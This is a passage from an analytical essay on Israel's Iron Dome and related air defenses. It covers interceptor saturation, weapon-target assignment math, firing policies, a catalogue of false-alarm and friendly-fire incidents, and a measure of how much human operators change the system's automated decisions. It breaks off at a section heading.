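In a large salvo, the launchers may run short of interceptors before the officer runs out of time. A battery has 60 to 80 interceptors ready to fire. The War Zone's *Continuous Mass Rocket Attacks Pose New Challenges For Israel’s Iron Dome System* (2021) reports that Israel fires two at each target in at least some cases, though perhaps not during saturation attacks. Firing two at each of the 55 selected rockets in the table would take 110 interceptors. Firing one at each would nearly empty a battery with three launchers, and reloading takes minutes. Neighboring batteries can help only where their coverage overlaps, so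 most of the country's interceptors can't be used against an attack on one area.

Saturation begins when the battery can't engage every rocket it has selected. Suppose 55 rockets are heading for towns and each interceptor works 90% of the time. With one interceptor per rocket, five or six get through. If the battery has only 40 interceptors left, four of the rockets it engages get through, as do the 15 it can't engage, for a total of 19. Armstrong calls high-performing defenses "fragile" because damage on the ground rises sharply once an attack exceeds their capacity.

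Reuters' *Israel’s Iron Dome put to test by large-scale Gaza rocket attacks* (2021) instead described the mass launches as an attempt to exploit the defense's failure rate. But a 10% failure rate lets through the same number of rockets whether they arrive in five minutes or over a day. Launching them together helps the attacker only if it overloads the interceptors, the crew or some other part of the defense.

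It is hard to tell how often that happened in 2021. Israel reported intercepting 90% of the rockets it engaged, about the same as in 2014. Yet Armstrong calculated that during the first four days one Israeli died for every 206 rockets that reached the country, compared with one for every 1,429 in 2014. More accurate rockets and larger warheads probably explain some of the difference. An equipment malfunction also briefly disabled one Iron Dome system and let extra rockets through.

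A C-RAM gun saturates much sooner because it can fire at only one projectile at a time. The 5-kilometer mortar bomb from the earlier example is in range for about 10 seconds before it lands. With a three-second safety margin and four-second bursts, the gun can finish one burst and perhaps most of another before a group of such bombs arrives. Its magazine holds enough for about five bursts. Faster approval would help a base little against a ten-bomb salvo, but a second gun would roughly double the number of bombs the base could engage.

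### Which interceptor for which rocket

When several rockets arrive together, the battle management computer has to match interceptors to rockets, which military researchers call the weapon-target assignment problem. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that the best plan in a simple version of the problem is to spread the interceptors as evenly as possible across the rockets. In this version, all the rockets are identical, all the interceptors are identical, and the battery launches every interceptor at once, before seeing any results.

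Let n be the number of rockets and p the chance that one interceptor succeeds. If there are enough interceptors for k per rocket, with r left over, the expected number of rockets that get through is

(n − r)(1 − p)^k + r(1 − p)^(k+1)

because r of the rockets face one extra interceptor. Suppose a battery has six interceptors for four rockets, and each interceptor works 90% of the time. Then k is 1 and r is 2, and the even plan lets through 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.01, or 0.22 rockets on average.

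| Interceptors fired at each of the four rockets | Expected number that get through |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.22 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.30 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1.03 |

If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, the first one fired at a rocket cuts the rocket's chance of getting through to 10%, the second to 1%, and the third to 0.1%. Each additional shot at the same rocket adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the battery should fire once at every rocket before firing twice at any. This is why a commander might want two interceptors for a lone rocket but only one for each rocket in a salvo. The calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently, but if the first one misses because the radar track is wrong, a second one following the same track will probably miss too.

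Hong also compares the even plan with random assignment. With 18 interceptors, 20 rockets and a 90% success rate, the even plan lets through 3.8 rockets on average and random assignment lets through 8.7. Two batteries that picked targets without coordinating would probably fall between these figures, since both might fire at the same rocket and leave another alone. Sharing a salvo between batteries saves work only if their computers also coordinate which battery engages each rocket.

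Real rockets differ in how dangerous they are and which launchers can reach them, which makes the problem much harder. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites Lloyd and Witsenhausen's 1986 result that weapon allocation is NP-complete, so no known method finds the best plan quickly in every large case. If each rocket has 800 possible interceptions, as Defense Update reports, two rockets have 640,000 combinations and five have more than 300 trillion.

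The software presumably uses shortcuts to find a good plan in time, and an officer can't check whether a better one exists. Changing a single launch is also riskier in a salvo, because the change may use an interceptor that the computer had reserved for another rocket.

Someone also has to decide what the best plan should achieve. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) distinguishes between destroying as many attacking weapons as possible and preserving as much as possible of what they threaten. Suppose four rockets are heading for each of two power stations, a single hit would disable a station, and the battery has four interceptors that each work 90% of the time. If it fires each one at a different rocket, it destroys 3.6 rockets on average, whichever four it chooses. But if it splits the interceptors evenly between the stations, at least two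 rockets reach each station and both stations are disabled. If it uses all four to protect one station, that station has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of escaping damage.

The computer can calculate either plan, but giving up a power station is a decision for a commander. The conflict is less severe when rockets fall on houses spread across a town, because each interception prevents some harm on its own.

### Firing again after a miss

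If there is time, a battery can fire one interceptor, see whether it worked, and fire another only after a miss. If each interceptor has a 90% success rate, this fails 1% of the time, the same as firing two together, but uses an average of 1.1 interceptors per rocket instead of two. For 55 rockets, that is about 60 interceptors rather than 110.

A second attempt requires another interceptor flight and a few seconds to judge the result of the first. On the 2008 figures, this adds about 18 seconds, which fits within the 36-second window for a 20-kilometer rocket but not the 4-second window for a 5-kilometer one. On the faster figures, a second attempt takes about 11 of the 15 seconds available for the 5-kilometer rocket. The remaining four seconds would be enough to approve the first shot but not to consider the second separately. So for rockets fired from nearby, the choice between one interceptor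 and two has to be made before the first interceptor is launched.

*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a defense that fires a fixed number of shots in each round, with results visible only when the round ends. It considers three goals: clearing the attack as fast as possible, stopping every threat by a deadline, and avoiding wasted shots. If all the threats are equally hard to hit, spreading the shots evenly over the remaining threats is the best rule for all three goals.

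If some threats are harder to hit than others, the best rule depends on the goal. A commander who expects another salvo may want a rule that saves interceptors, while one protecting a site that can't survive a single hit may want one that maximizes the chance of stopping every threat. Chen and colleagues also find that spreading shots evenly is still sensible when nobody knows how hard each threat is to hit, which is often the case with rockets made in small workshops.

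### October 7, 2023

Iron Dome crews faced an even longer barrage when Hamas attacked southern Israel on October 7, 2023. Lieutenant N, an officer with a battery on the Gaza front, describes that morning in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams*. She was asleep when the alarms went off at 6:30, an hour and a half before her shift. She ran to the battery in about 45 seconds, took over command and stayed until 10:30. Militants fired around 3,000 rockets in those four hours.

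That is one rocket every 4.8 seconds, slightly longer than an approval takes, but the figure seems to cover the whole attack, not just the rockets N's battery handled. If 40% of the rockets needed a decision and five batteries shared them equally, each crew would have had 240 decisions, or an average of one a minute. The number of batteries is a guess, and the rockets would not have arrived evenly, but N probably didn't have to approve a shot every five seconds for four hours.

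Asked how she managed with so many threats on the screen, N said it was "all automatic in your head". She was describing trained reactions, like those of the firefighting commanders Klein studied, not a battery firing on its own. N gave no example of refusing a shot that morning, so we can't tell from her account how closely she checked each proposal.

She also had work that the calculation leaves out. Gunmen were near the battery, and she and another commander had to keep track of what was happening outside. Some of her soldiers had families in the towns under attack, so she had to decide how much to tell them while they were operating the interceptors. A separate team kept resupplying the battery, so it didn't run out of ammunition. Three soldiers from her battalion died when they drove into a Hamas ambush on the way to collect more interceptors.

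Moshe Patel said in CSIS's *Israel's Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* (2024) that his organization, which develops Israel's missile defenses, had already simulated and tested scenarios like the October 7 rocket attack. Once the war began, it worked with the air force to set priorities, make modifications and decide where to deploy the systems. Crews had practiced their response in advance, and commanders then adjusted the rules.

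### What commanders decide beforehand

Lieutenant Colonel Liran Cohen, then commander of the Iron Dome battalion, told Israel Hayom that the commander of an interception center has full discretion within the policy for the area he protects (Lapidot, 2016). But Cohen also said that once a target meets the criteria, the operator intercepts it. The discretion therefore seems to apply mainly to cases that the policy leaves open.

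Defense officials told Lapidot that only one of the hundreds of interceptions in 2014 later proved unnecessary, and they credited the decision to keep a person involved. But a computer that selected targets well under a sensible policy could have produced the same record. Because the record measures how well the whole arrangement worked, it can't isolate what the operators contributed.

The most basic rule is which places to defend. Shai, the former air defense commander, wrote while Iron Dome was in development that no army can protect everything, so a commander often has to ask what *not* to defend. He cited a lecture by Gadi Eisenkot, then head of Israel's Northern Command, who said that Iron Dome's main purpose was to protect military bases and headquarters rather than civilians. In practice, Iron Dome has protected many towns. If commanders leave a place off the map of defended areas,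 the computer won't mark a rocket heading there as a threat, and the crew would have to notice it themselves.

People must also choose how readily the system treats a radar echo as a rocket. High sensitivity helps detect small rockets and short flights but produces more false alarms, as in the 2018 launches at machine-gun fire. Joanna van der Merwe, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that attackers can learn the limits of these preset parameters and fire outside them, for instance by using very short flights.

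No-fire zones keep interceptors away from friendly aircraft, but larger zones give the computer fewer ways to intercept a rocket. Commanders who expect heavy helicopter traffic one evening might enlarge the zones and then shrink them the next morning.

The remaining rules cover how many interceptors to fire at each target, how many to keep in reserve, and what to let fall when supplies run low. Shai lists these among the hard questions commanders need to train for. A senior air defense officer told Lapidot that because Israel can't intercept everything, it has to make sure it can stop the biggest threats.

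### Quiet periods and emergencies

Brigadier General Haimovich, then head of Israel's air defenses, told Ynetnews in 2018 that in quiet periods he would intercept threats that he would not intercept in an emergency. He said he would fire two interceptors at a threat if necessary and wasn't afraid of running out. Being more selective in an emergency makes sense even with a large national stock, because a salvo can still empty one battery's launchers.

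The imaginary 100-rocket attack from the selection threshold example shows how much such a policy matters. About 20 of the rockets would land in a town if not intercepted. The table assumes that the crew approves every proposed shot and that each interceptor has a 90% chance of working.

| Policy | Interceptors used | Rockets that hit the town |
|---|---|---|
| Engage above a 5% chance of a hit, two interceptors each | 80 | 0.8 |
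| Engage above 5%, one each | 40 | 2.6 |
| Engage above 25%, one each | 25 | 3.9 |
| Engage above 50%, one each | 15 | 7.5 |

The first policy would suit a quiet period with full launchers. A commander who has to economize should start by giving up the second interceptor, which saves about 22 interceptors for each additional hit on the town. Raising the threshold from 5% to 25% saves 11 per additional hit, and raising it to 50% saves only about three more per additional hit. These numbers depend on how certain the computer's predictions are, so the best order could differ in a real attack. In this example, the choice of policy alone changes the number of hits by a factor of nine.

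On July 19, 2026, Iron Dome fired in circumstances that fit Haimovich's rule for quiet periods. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Air Force fires Iron Dome at fragments from Iranian missile*, it fired at fragments of a missile that Iran had launched at Jordan, after the American Aegis system had hit the warhead. This was Iron Dome's first use against an Iranian threat during a ceasefire that had begun more than three months earlier. During a heavy barrage, the crew might have had better uses for the interceptor.

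### How the policy has changed since 2024

Van der Merwe warned after the 2021 fighting that updates to Iron Dome would come too slowly at the peak of a conflict. Israel has since shortened the update process. Patel said that before Iran's attack in April 2024, each shift trained for different scenarios. During the June 2025 war with Iran, Major L., a battery commander, told Ynet that her unit staffed its shifts and divided up tasks according to whether it expected drones or rockets.

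By March 2026, Israel's air defense force was trying to learn from each volley before the next arrived. Its chief of staff, Colonel L., told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that 25 engineers at a time worked in an air force bunker, analyzing each volley, including the successful interceptions. The analysis took minutes, compared with days in 2025. Colonel L. was speaking mainly about ballistic missiles. Engineers may need much longer to change and test software, but a commander can move a battery or change a firing rule as soon as the analysis is ready.

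Events that same month gave the clearest evidence that the military sets interception policy. Iranian ballistic missiles hit the cities of Arad and Dimona after interceptors from David's Sling, the defense tier above Iron Dome, missed them. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026) reports that the military acknowledged adjusting its interception strategy and was using David's Sling more often against missiles that Arrow, a longer-range and more expensive system, would otherwise engage.

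According to All Israel News, the choice between systems is largely automated but follows an air force policy that accounts for interceptor stocks and which batteries are active. The adjustment concerned ballistic missiles rather than the short-range rockets that Iron Dome usually handles, but it still shows that air force commanders can decide which factors a computer uses to make the immediate choice.

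Israel denied that a shortage caused the change, and Colonel L. also said there was nothing to worry about. Officials would have good reason to deny a shortage even if there were one, since an enemy that knew stocks were low would keep firing. There are only indirect signs of pressure on Iron Dome's own supply. In 2014 the United States provided about $225 million in emergency aid to replenish it. In 2026 Patel's organization was working to speed up interceptor production in Israel and the United States, according to *Iron Dome's next leap* (Bihler, 2026).

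Interceptor stocks for larger systems have become a concern for heads of government. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) cites a New York Times report that President Trump set aside plans to escalate against Iran partly because the response could use up Patriot and other interceptors. The United States had already fired more than 1,200 Patriots in the war, at over $4 million each. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, cautioned that outsiders cannot know whether the shortage was the decisive reason.

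### Pairing Iron Dome with a laser

Israel hopes Iron Beam, a high-power laser, will relieve the pressure on its interceptor stocks. In tests that the Defense Ministry announced on June 30, 2026, operators ran scenarios with both weapons from Iron Dome's battle management center. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that this setup should eventually let commanders switch between missile and laser depending on the threat, availability, and cost. The ministry also said that Iron Dome's upgrades help it handle large, concentrated salvos, but declined to give technical details.

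A laser pulse costs a few dollars, compared with about $50,000 for an interceptor, and the laser has no magazine to empty. Greenberg reports that the laser destroys a target four to five seconds after locking on, at a range of up to 10 kilometers. Over five minutes of evenly spaced fire, one laser could in principle destroy 60 rockets, more than the 55 selected in the workload example.

A laser would be less effective against rockets that arrive together. A rocket traveling at 443 meters per second covers 10 kilometers in about 23 seconds, so one laser could destroy at most four or five of them before they landed. Cloud, rain and dust also weaken the beam. Interceptors will still be needed for sudden bursts and bad weather, but a laser could conserve them by handling slower, steadier fire.

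Cheaper shots could also give the crew more to approve. If a shot costs almost nothing, commanders have less reason to let a rocket fall because it might be harmless, and they can lower the selection threshold. In the imaginary attack of 100 rockets, lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% raises the number of shots from 15 to 40 and the approval time from 60 seconds to 160.

Neither Greenberg nor Bihler says whether an operator has to approve each laser shot. If the laser took five seconds per target and then waited four seconds for the next approval, it would be idle almost half the time. The crew could avoid most of that delay by approving the next target while the laser was still engaging the current one.

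## False alarms and friendly fire: what the crews did

When an officer approves the computer's proposal to fire at a real rocket, nobody outside the cabin can tell whether the officer checked anything. Mistakes are more informative because a careful person might have refused to fire at a burst of gunfire or a friendly drone. Each case therefore raises the question of what the crew knew and whether an automatic battery with the same data would have acted differently. Most of the cases below are Israeli, and much of the public information about them comes from the military's own first inquiries.

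### Machine-gun fire, March 25, 2018

Hamas held a large live-fire exercise in the Gaza Strip that Sunday. Late in the evening, Iron Dome's radar detected heavy machine-gun fire, and the software classified it as rockets heading for Zikim, a coastal community just north of Gaza. Sirens sounded in Sderot and two rural districts, and interceptors launched one after another, although nobody had fired a rocket at Israel. About two hours later, according to Ynetnews, an Israeli tank attacked two observation posts in northern Gaza.

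Reports of the number of interceptors range from 10 to about 20. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) and *IDF official* (Guttman, 2018) both give 10. The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* gives 11 in its headline, but the article describes residents' videos of salvos of five, three and four, which add up to 12. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, gives about 20. The most likely number is 10 to 12, although the videos could have missed a salvo. At $50,000 each, that many interceptors cost $500,000 to $600,000.

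Brigadier General Haimovich, the air defense commander, blamed "over-sensitivity" and in the same briefing denied that there had been any human or technical error. These statements can both be true. A bullet follows a ballistic arc, so the software could have calculated the path correctly while misidentifying the object. Ahronheim reports that the air force had deliberately raised the system's sensitivity because of demonstrations planned in Gaza for the following weeks. The software and crew then acted as their settings and orders required, so any mistake was made by whoever chose the settings. Haimovich defended that choice too, telling reporters that the air force looks for a balance between keeping the system sensitive and avoiding unneeded launches, and that "the tension is constant."

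The crew had five seconds and a track that resembled a rocket's. The Jewish Press reported that the army was monitoring the exercise, but it isn't clear whether the crew knew about it. Knowing might not have helped much, because an exercise makes stray gunfire more likely but could also be cover for a real attack. Under the rule, the crew had no reason to work out what the object was. Haimovich said he "did not care at the time" whether it was a mortar, a rocket or a heavy machine gun.

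The officer could have saved the interceptors by refusing, but approving was reasonable. On the illustrative figures used earlier, firing two interceptors is worth the money if there is more than about a 2% chance that the target is real, and nobody could have been 98% sure in five seconds that there was no rocket. The later salvos are a little harder to defend, because the first interceptors had already found no target. But The War Zone describes the launches as coming in rapid succession, so the crew may have had no time to notice.

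An automatic battery with the same settings would also have fired. Haimovich said the battery commander made the right decision, and called the crew's choice "brave, sharp and professional." Other crews could reasonably have concluded that firing at a false alarm is a forgivable mistake.

### Other false alarms near Gaza

The air force had seen the same problem more than two years earlier, in November 2015, when gunfire inside Gaza set off sirens and the Ashkelon battery launched an interceptor. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) attributes the launch to recent upgrades that had made the system highly sensitive. The interceptor exploded in midair when it became clear that it had no target. Ynet doesn't report whether the crew ordered the explosion or the missile destroyed itself, nor what the crew saw before launching.

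On October 24, 2019, a battery fired at least two interceptors after what the military called a misidentification. *IDF troops unnecessarily launch Iron Dome interceptor missiles in false alarm* (Gross, 2019) cites Palestinian reports that armed groups had test-fired two rockets out to sea. The crew had therefore probably detected real rockets but misjudged where they were going. Such a mistake is easy to make early in a flight near the coast, when the predicted impact area can still include both open water and a town. The IDF wouldn't confirm this explanation, and The Jewish Press (2019) reports a competing claim from Gaza that the target was a drone. It also quotes the IDF as saying that the soldiers had fired "in accordance with policy."

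On February 4, 2023, a crew launched two interceptors over Sderot, and the IDF announced that it had shot down a drone. It withdrew the claim a day later, and it remained unclear whether there had been any target. *IDF defends use of Iron Dome after walking back claim* (Fabian, 2023) reports that the IDF's inquiry still found that the crew had fired "with correct operational judgment." The finding may be fair, since a decision can be sound on the available data and still turn out wrong. But the IDF had defended its crews on similar grounds in 2018 and 2019. It seems to judge them by whether they followed the rules, which reveals little about how carefully they checked the data.

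The following evening, machine-gun fire again set off sirens around Sderot, but this time Iron Dome did not fire. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF opens probe after rocket alarms ‘unnecessarily’ sound in Sderot, border towns*, the IDF said this was "in accordance with its interception protocol." If an officer had reviewed and rejected a proposed shot, this would be the best public example of a human check working.

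It is unclear from the IDF's statements whether that happened. A "protocol" could be a rule in the software or an order that the crew applied. The Jerusalem Post reported that over-sensitivity had probably triggered the alarm, and that there were projectiles but none that posed a danger. This is weak evidence for a software rule, because the computer normally doesn't propose a shot when it predicts no harm to a defended area. The IDF's silence about the crew also suggests a software rule, because the IDF had just defended the judgment of soldiers who fired and would have had at least as much reason to mention soldiers who held back.

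### Israeli drones

During the fighting of May 2021, an Iron Dome battery shot down a Skylark, a small reconnaissance drone that Israeli artillery soldiers launch by hand. The crew took it for a hostile aircraft approaching from Gaza. Hamas was also flying drones that month, and Iron Dome had just shot down a drone in combat for the first time. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021) notes that a drone this size, about seven kilograms, is very unlikely to carry the electronics that identify larger aircraft as friendly.

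According to a report by the broadcaster Kan 11, summarized in The Jewish Press (2021), investigators in the preliminary inquiry blamed human error but found that the battery had followed its protocols. The Skylark's operator, who belonged to the Artillery Corps, had not coordinated the flight with the air force, which runs Iron Dome, and then failed to answer a query. A source told Kan 11 that after this it was "inevitable" that the drone would come down.

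Someone on the Israeli side did try to check but got no answer, and the crew treated the silence as a reason to shoot. A rule that gave slow drones another minute might have saved this one, though at some risk if it had been carrying explosives. Human authorization did not change the outcome, even though the crew apparently had time to get information from outside the cabin.

A year later, on the Lebanese border, operators fired two interceptors at an Israeli drone they believed belonged to Hezbollah. Both missed, according to Ynet's *Iron Dome triggered on Lebanon border after misidentification* (2022), so the drone survived even though no one corrected the mistake. The military again blamed a misidentification.

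Such errors became more common in the north during the war that began in October 2023. Calcalist's *Iron Dome's new nemesis* describes a Tamir interceptor destroying a Skylark drone that was scanning the area near the border town of Shlomi on behalf of Israeli troops, about eight months into the war. Senior officers told the newspaper that false identifications had already brought down several Skylarks, and that crews had also killed migrating cranes. Flocks of birds can fly at similar altitudes and speeds to drones and look just as faint on radar. "And when there is doubt, we launch Iron Dome interceptors," one officer said. The IDF had not released a total for such errors.

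Lack of time doesn't fully explain these mistakes. A crew can have minutes to respond to a drone, compared with seconds for a rocket, although it has less time if the drone is launched from just across the border. The crews needed a reliable list of the Israeli drones in the air and a rule for doubtful cases that didn't always favor firing.

### The F-15 and the patrol boat

The clearest case of a crew preventing an accident also came from the May 2021 fighting. An Iron Dome interceptor flew toward an Israeli F-15 fighter, and the crew on the ground destroyed the missile seconds before impact, according to Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict*. The pilots didn't know about it until they landed and found shrapnel damage on the fuselage.

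Israeli television channels disagreed about how the incident started. Channel 12 reported that the crew fired at a rocket, but when the jet entered the area, the interceptor changed direction and locked onto it, according to Israel National News. Channel 13 reported that the battery mistook the jet for a rocket and targeted it from the beginning, according to The EurAsian Times' *IAF’ F-15 Fighter Jet Almost Shot-Down By Israeli Iron Dome*. The IDF called the incident complex and said it was investigating.

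If Channel 12 was right, the crew approved a proper shot and the missile went astray afterward, but if Channel 13 was right, the authorization itself failed because the crew approved a shot at their own air force. In both versions, a person then stepped in and very probably saved two lives. The case confirms that an Iron Dome crew can destroy an interceptor in flight, which had only seemed likely from the system's design.

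Israel Hayom and Channel 12 reported that shrapnel from the interceptor hit the plane, which suggests that the jet narrowly escaped. An interceptor covers about 850 meters per second at top speed, so the jet might have been lost if the crew had hesitated another second or two. American Patriot crews made no such correction over Iraq in 2003, when they shot down a British and an American jet.

On August 25, 2024, a battery in northern Israel launched a Tamir interceptor at one or two Hezbollah drones off the coast, and the missile struck an Israeli navy patrol boat. It killed a 21-year-old sailor, David Moshe Ben Shitrit, and wounded two others. All Israel News reports that investigators initially estimated the missile had switched targets in flight for unknown reasons. They also considered whether it had hit a drone and sent fragments into the boat, but they found unexploded parts of the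 interceptor on board, which fits a direct hit better.

The crew's decision to fire seems to have been correct, since the drone was real and hostile. The inquiry's first findings don't show whether anyone saw the missile turn or tried to destroy it. A boat may also be harder to notice on an air defense display than a fighter jet.

The IDF called this a malfunction "that we have not yet encountered." That is hard to reconcile with Channel 12's account of the F-15, in which an interceptor also switched targets. The IDF may have meant only that no interceptor had hit a boat before. If not, the statement gives some support to Channel 13's version, in which the battery aimed at the jet from the start.

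### A drone that operators dismissed

Operators can also stop a system from firing when it should. On July 19, 2024, a drone launched from Yemen hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv and killed a civilian. Israel's radars had detected it a few minutes earlier. An air force official told journalists that people had classified the drone as no threat, according to Lappin and Binnie in *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*.

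The official said that the air force doesn't rely on automatic classification for such targets. Its operators interpret the radar data and rule out birds, clouds and harmless aircraft. This drone came from the west, over the Mediterranean, as most civilian flights do. Another threat was approaching from the east at about the same time and may have drawn the operators' attention. But the drone was flying low, unlike an airliner, and the air force had anticipated attacks from the west.

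This was a failure of the wider air defense network, not necessarily of an Iron Dome crew, but it still matters for judging what people contribute. The computer classifies rockets and the officer mostly agrees, whereas the operators' own reading of the data can decide what happens with a drone, so a careless reading does more damage. Software that flagged every low, unidentified aircraft might have caught this one, but it would also have led to more shots at Skylarks and cranes.

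### Six launches in two months

In the summer of 2026, while Israeli forces were operating inside southern Lebanon, Israel's air defenses repeatedly fired at things that were not attacks. Most of the announcements mention only "an interceptor" and don't name the system. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il identifies the system used on September 5 as Iron Dome.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Reported by |
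|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Israeli artillery fire directed at Lebanon | Israel National News |
| August 5 | Israeli fire in southern Lebanon | Israel National News |
| August 12 | Israeli fire in southern Lebanon | NEWSru.co.il |
| August 18 | A false target near Zar'it, on the Lebanese border | Israel National News |
| September 5 | Israeli fire in the southern Gaza Strip | Israel National News |
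| September 25 | A false identification over southern Lebanon | Israel National News |

Four of the six targets were Israel's own fire, which is surprising because a shell flying away from Israel should have a predicted impact point well outside any Israeli town. The air force may have begun to protect troops inside Lebanon, so that fire landing near them looked like a threat. That would fit with the absence of sirens in Israeli communities during at least five of the six launches. In February 2023, by contrast, sirens had sounded without any interceptors being launched, so the decisions to sound sirens and to launch interceptors follow different rules.

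The IDF said most of these incidents were under review and did not say what the crews knew. Israeli soldiers were firing the artillery, so someone in the army knew about it. As with the Skylark in 2021, that information did not reach the battery in time. If it had, either the software or the officer could have ruled out the target.

On October 12 the IDF launched an interceptor at a suspicious object near its troops in southern Lebanon and could not identify the object afterward. The night before, radar and cameras had detected another object near the border, which then disappeared. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF investigates circumstances of recent interceptor launches toward Lebanon* quotes a military source who said that some officials thought from the start that the earlier object was a bunch of balloons.

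### Mistakes with the Phalanx gun

Much less is known about mistakes by C-RAM crews. The best evidence of near misses is the automatic aborts that protected friendly aircraft in Iraq, and crews may not have had to make a decision in those cases. The Army reviewed each attack and would probably have found any mistaken burst of fire, but its public figures give only the total numbers of interceptions and warnings.

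The naval version of the gun has a longer public history, including two accidents relevant to the crew's job. In 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* was in an automatic mode when it fired at chaff, the radar-reflecting strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of danger. Both aviators ejected and survived.

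A human check might have prevented the first accident, but the second happened because the *Yūgiri*'s officer got the check wrong. The officer knew a friendly plane was there and still misjudged when it was safe to shoot, in an exercise with no incoming fire to hurry the decision. Checking that the airspace is clear is also the most important part of a C-RAM crew's approval.

### The cases compared

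The last column of the table compares what happened with what an automatic battery would probably have done with the same data and settings.

| Case | What the system or its operators detected | What the crew did | Did people change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunfire, November 2015 | A rocket | Launched one interceptor | No |
| Gunfire, March 2018 | Rockets heading for Zikim | Launched 10 to 20 interceptors | No |
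| Probable sea launch, October 2019 | Rockets heading for Israel | Launched at least two | No |
| Skylark, May 2021 | A hostile drone | Fired after an inquiry went unanswered | No |
| F-15, May 2021 | A rocket, or the jet mistaken for one | Destroyed the interceptor in flight | Yes, they saved the jet |
| Israeli drone, May 2022 | A Hezbollah drone | Launched two, which missed | No |
| Possible drone, February 4, 2023 | A drone | Launched two | Probably not |
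| Gunfire, February 5, 2023 | Projectiles near Sderot | Did not fire | Unknown |
| Skylark, 2024 | A hostile drone | Shot it down | No |
| Tel Aviv, July 2024 | An aircraft from the west | Classified it as harmless | Yes, for the worse |
| Patrol boat, August 2024 | A real hostile drone | Fired, and the missile hit the boat | No |
| Six launches, summer 2026 | Supposed threats | Launched interceptors | Apparently not |

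In the one case where a crew clearly prevented harm, it used a veto after launch. No officer in the cases here is confirmed to have prevented a mistake by withholding authorization. But such a refusal would rarely become public, because when an officer decides that a track is false and holds fire, there is no launch or explosion for reporters to ask about. The table therefore leaves out almost all correct refusals, although it includes many of the mistaken approvals.

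The number of mistakes is also small compared with the number of engagements. Janes gives IDF figures of 692 Iron Dome interceptions in the 2014 war and 240 in two days of May 2019, plus another 437 in five days of May 2023. The Defense Ministry counts thousands more since October 2023. The table lists 15 launches or groups of launches that were mistaken or doubtful or that went astray, which is less than half a percent of the total. The true share is higher, because the IDF hasn't published the number of Skylarks and birds its crews have hit, and a wasted interceptor is easy to overlook during a barrage.

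Many of the known false launches happened in relatively quiet periods, as one would expect if false tracks appear at a steady rate. Suppose the radar produces two convincing false tracks a month. An officer who approved every proposal from the computer would be wrong half the time in a month with two dangerous rockets, but only about once in 500 times in a month with 1,000. A second look is therefore most useful in quiet periods, when Haimovich's rule told crews to fire if there was any chance of harm.

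Better evidence probably exists. A battle management computer could easily log each proposed shot and the officer's response. The air force could then compare those logs with what the radar tracks turned out to be, and measure how often officers refuse shots and how often those refusals are correct.

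## How much an approving operator can change

Logs of the crews' responses could also show how much the officers change outcomes. The simplest measure is based only on their power to refuse. A person scores 1/(N + 1) for an outcome, where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice alone to decide it. An Iron Dome battery that needs authorization launches nothing until the officer approves, so N is 0. The officer therefore scores 1 for every launch, even if they approve every one without looking at the screen.

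*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) argues that this measure is of limited use for designing systems because it applies to one known event at a time. The paper proposes a measure that averages over many events and estimates how much of the result comes from the person rather than the machine, so an officer who approves everything scores zero.

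### The human share

The measure relies on entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. A coin that lands heads 98% of the time is almost predictable and has 0.14 bit. The formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible outcome. Douer and Meyer define a person's causal responsibility, or human share for short, as

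human share = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and the machine finally take. The Y terms are the machine's measurements (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about Z that remains once all the Y terms are known. The share is 0 if the Y terms completely determine the final action, and 1 if the final action is independent of them.

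For a computer that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to a person, the formula shrinks to H(X | Y) / H(X), where Y is the computer's classification and X is the person's choice. Suppose the computer recommends firing half the time, and the officer reverses 2% of its recommendations at random, in both directions. The officer also ends up firing half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the only open question is whether the officer went along with it, which is as predictable as the 98% coin:

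H(X | Y) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 = 0.14 bit

The human share is therefore about 14%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Recommendations reversed | Uncertainty left | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bit | 1% |
| 2% | 0.14 bit | 14% |
| 10% | 0.47 bit | 47% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |
| All | 0 | 0% |

When the officer changes few decisions, the share is much higher than the percentage changed. An officer who always does the opposite of what the computer recommends is as predictable as one who always obeys, which explains the last row. If the officer can refuse a shot but can't launch when the computer recommends holding fire, reversing 2% of the "fire" recommendations gives a share of only 7%.

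The full definition is stricter than the short one. Suppose an officer refuses every shot at a rocket predicted to land within 50 meters of the edge of a town. Those refusals count in the short formula but not in the full one, because anyone with the computer's data could have predicted them.

### Influence and good judgment

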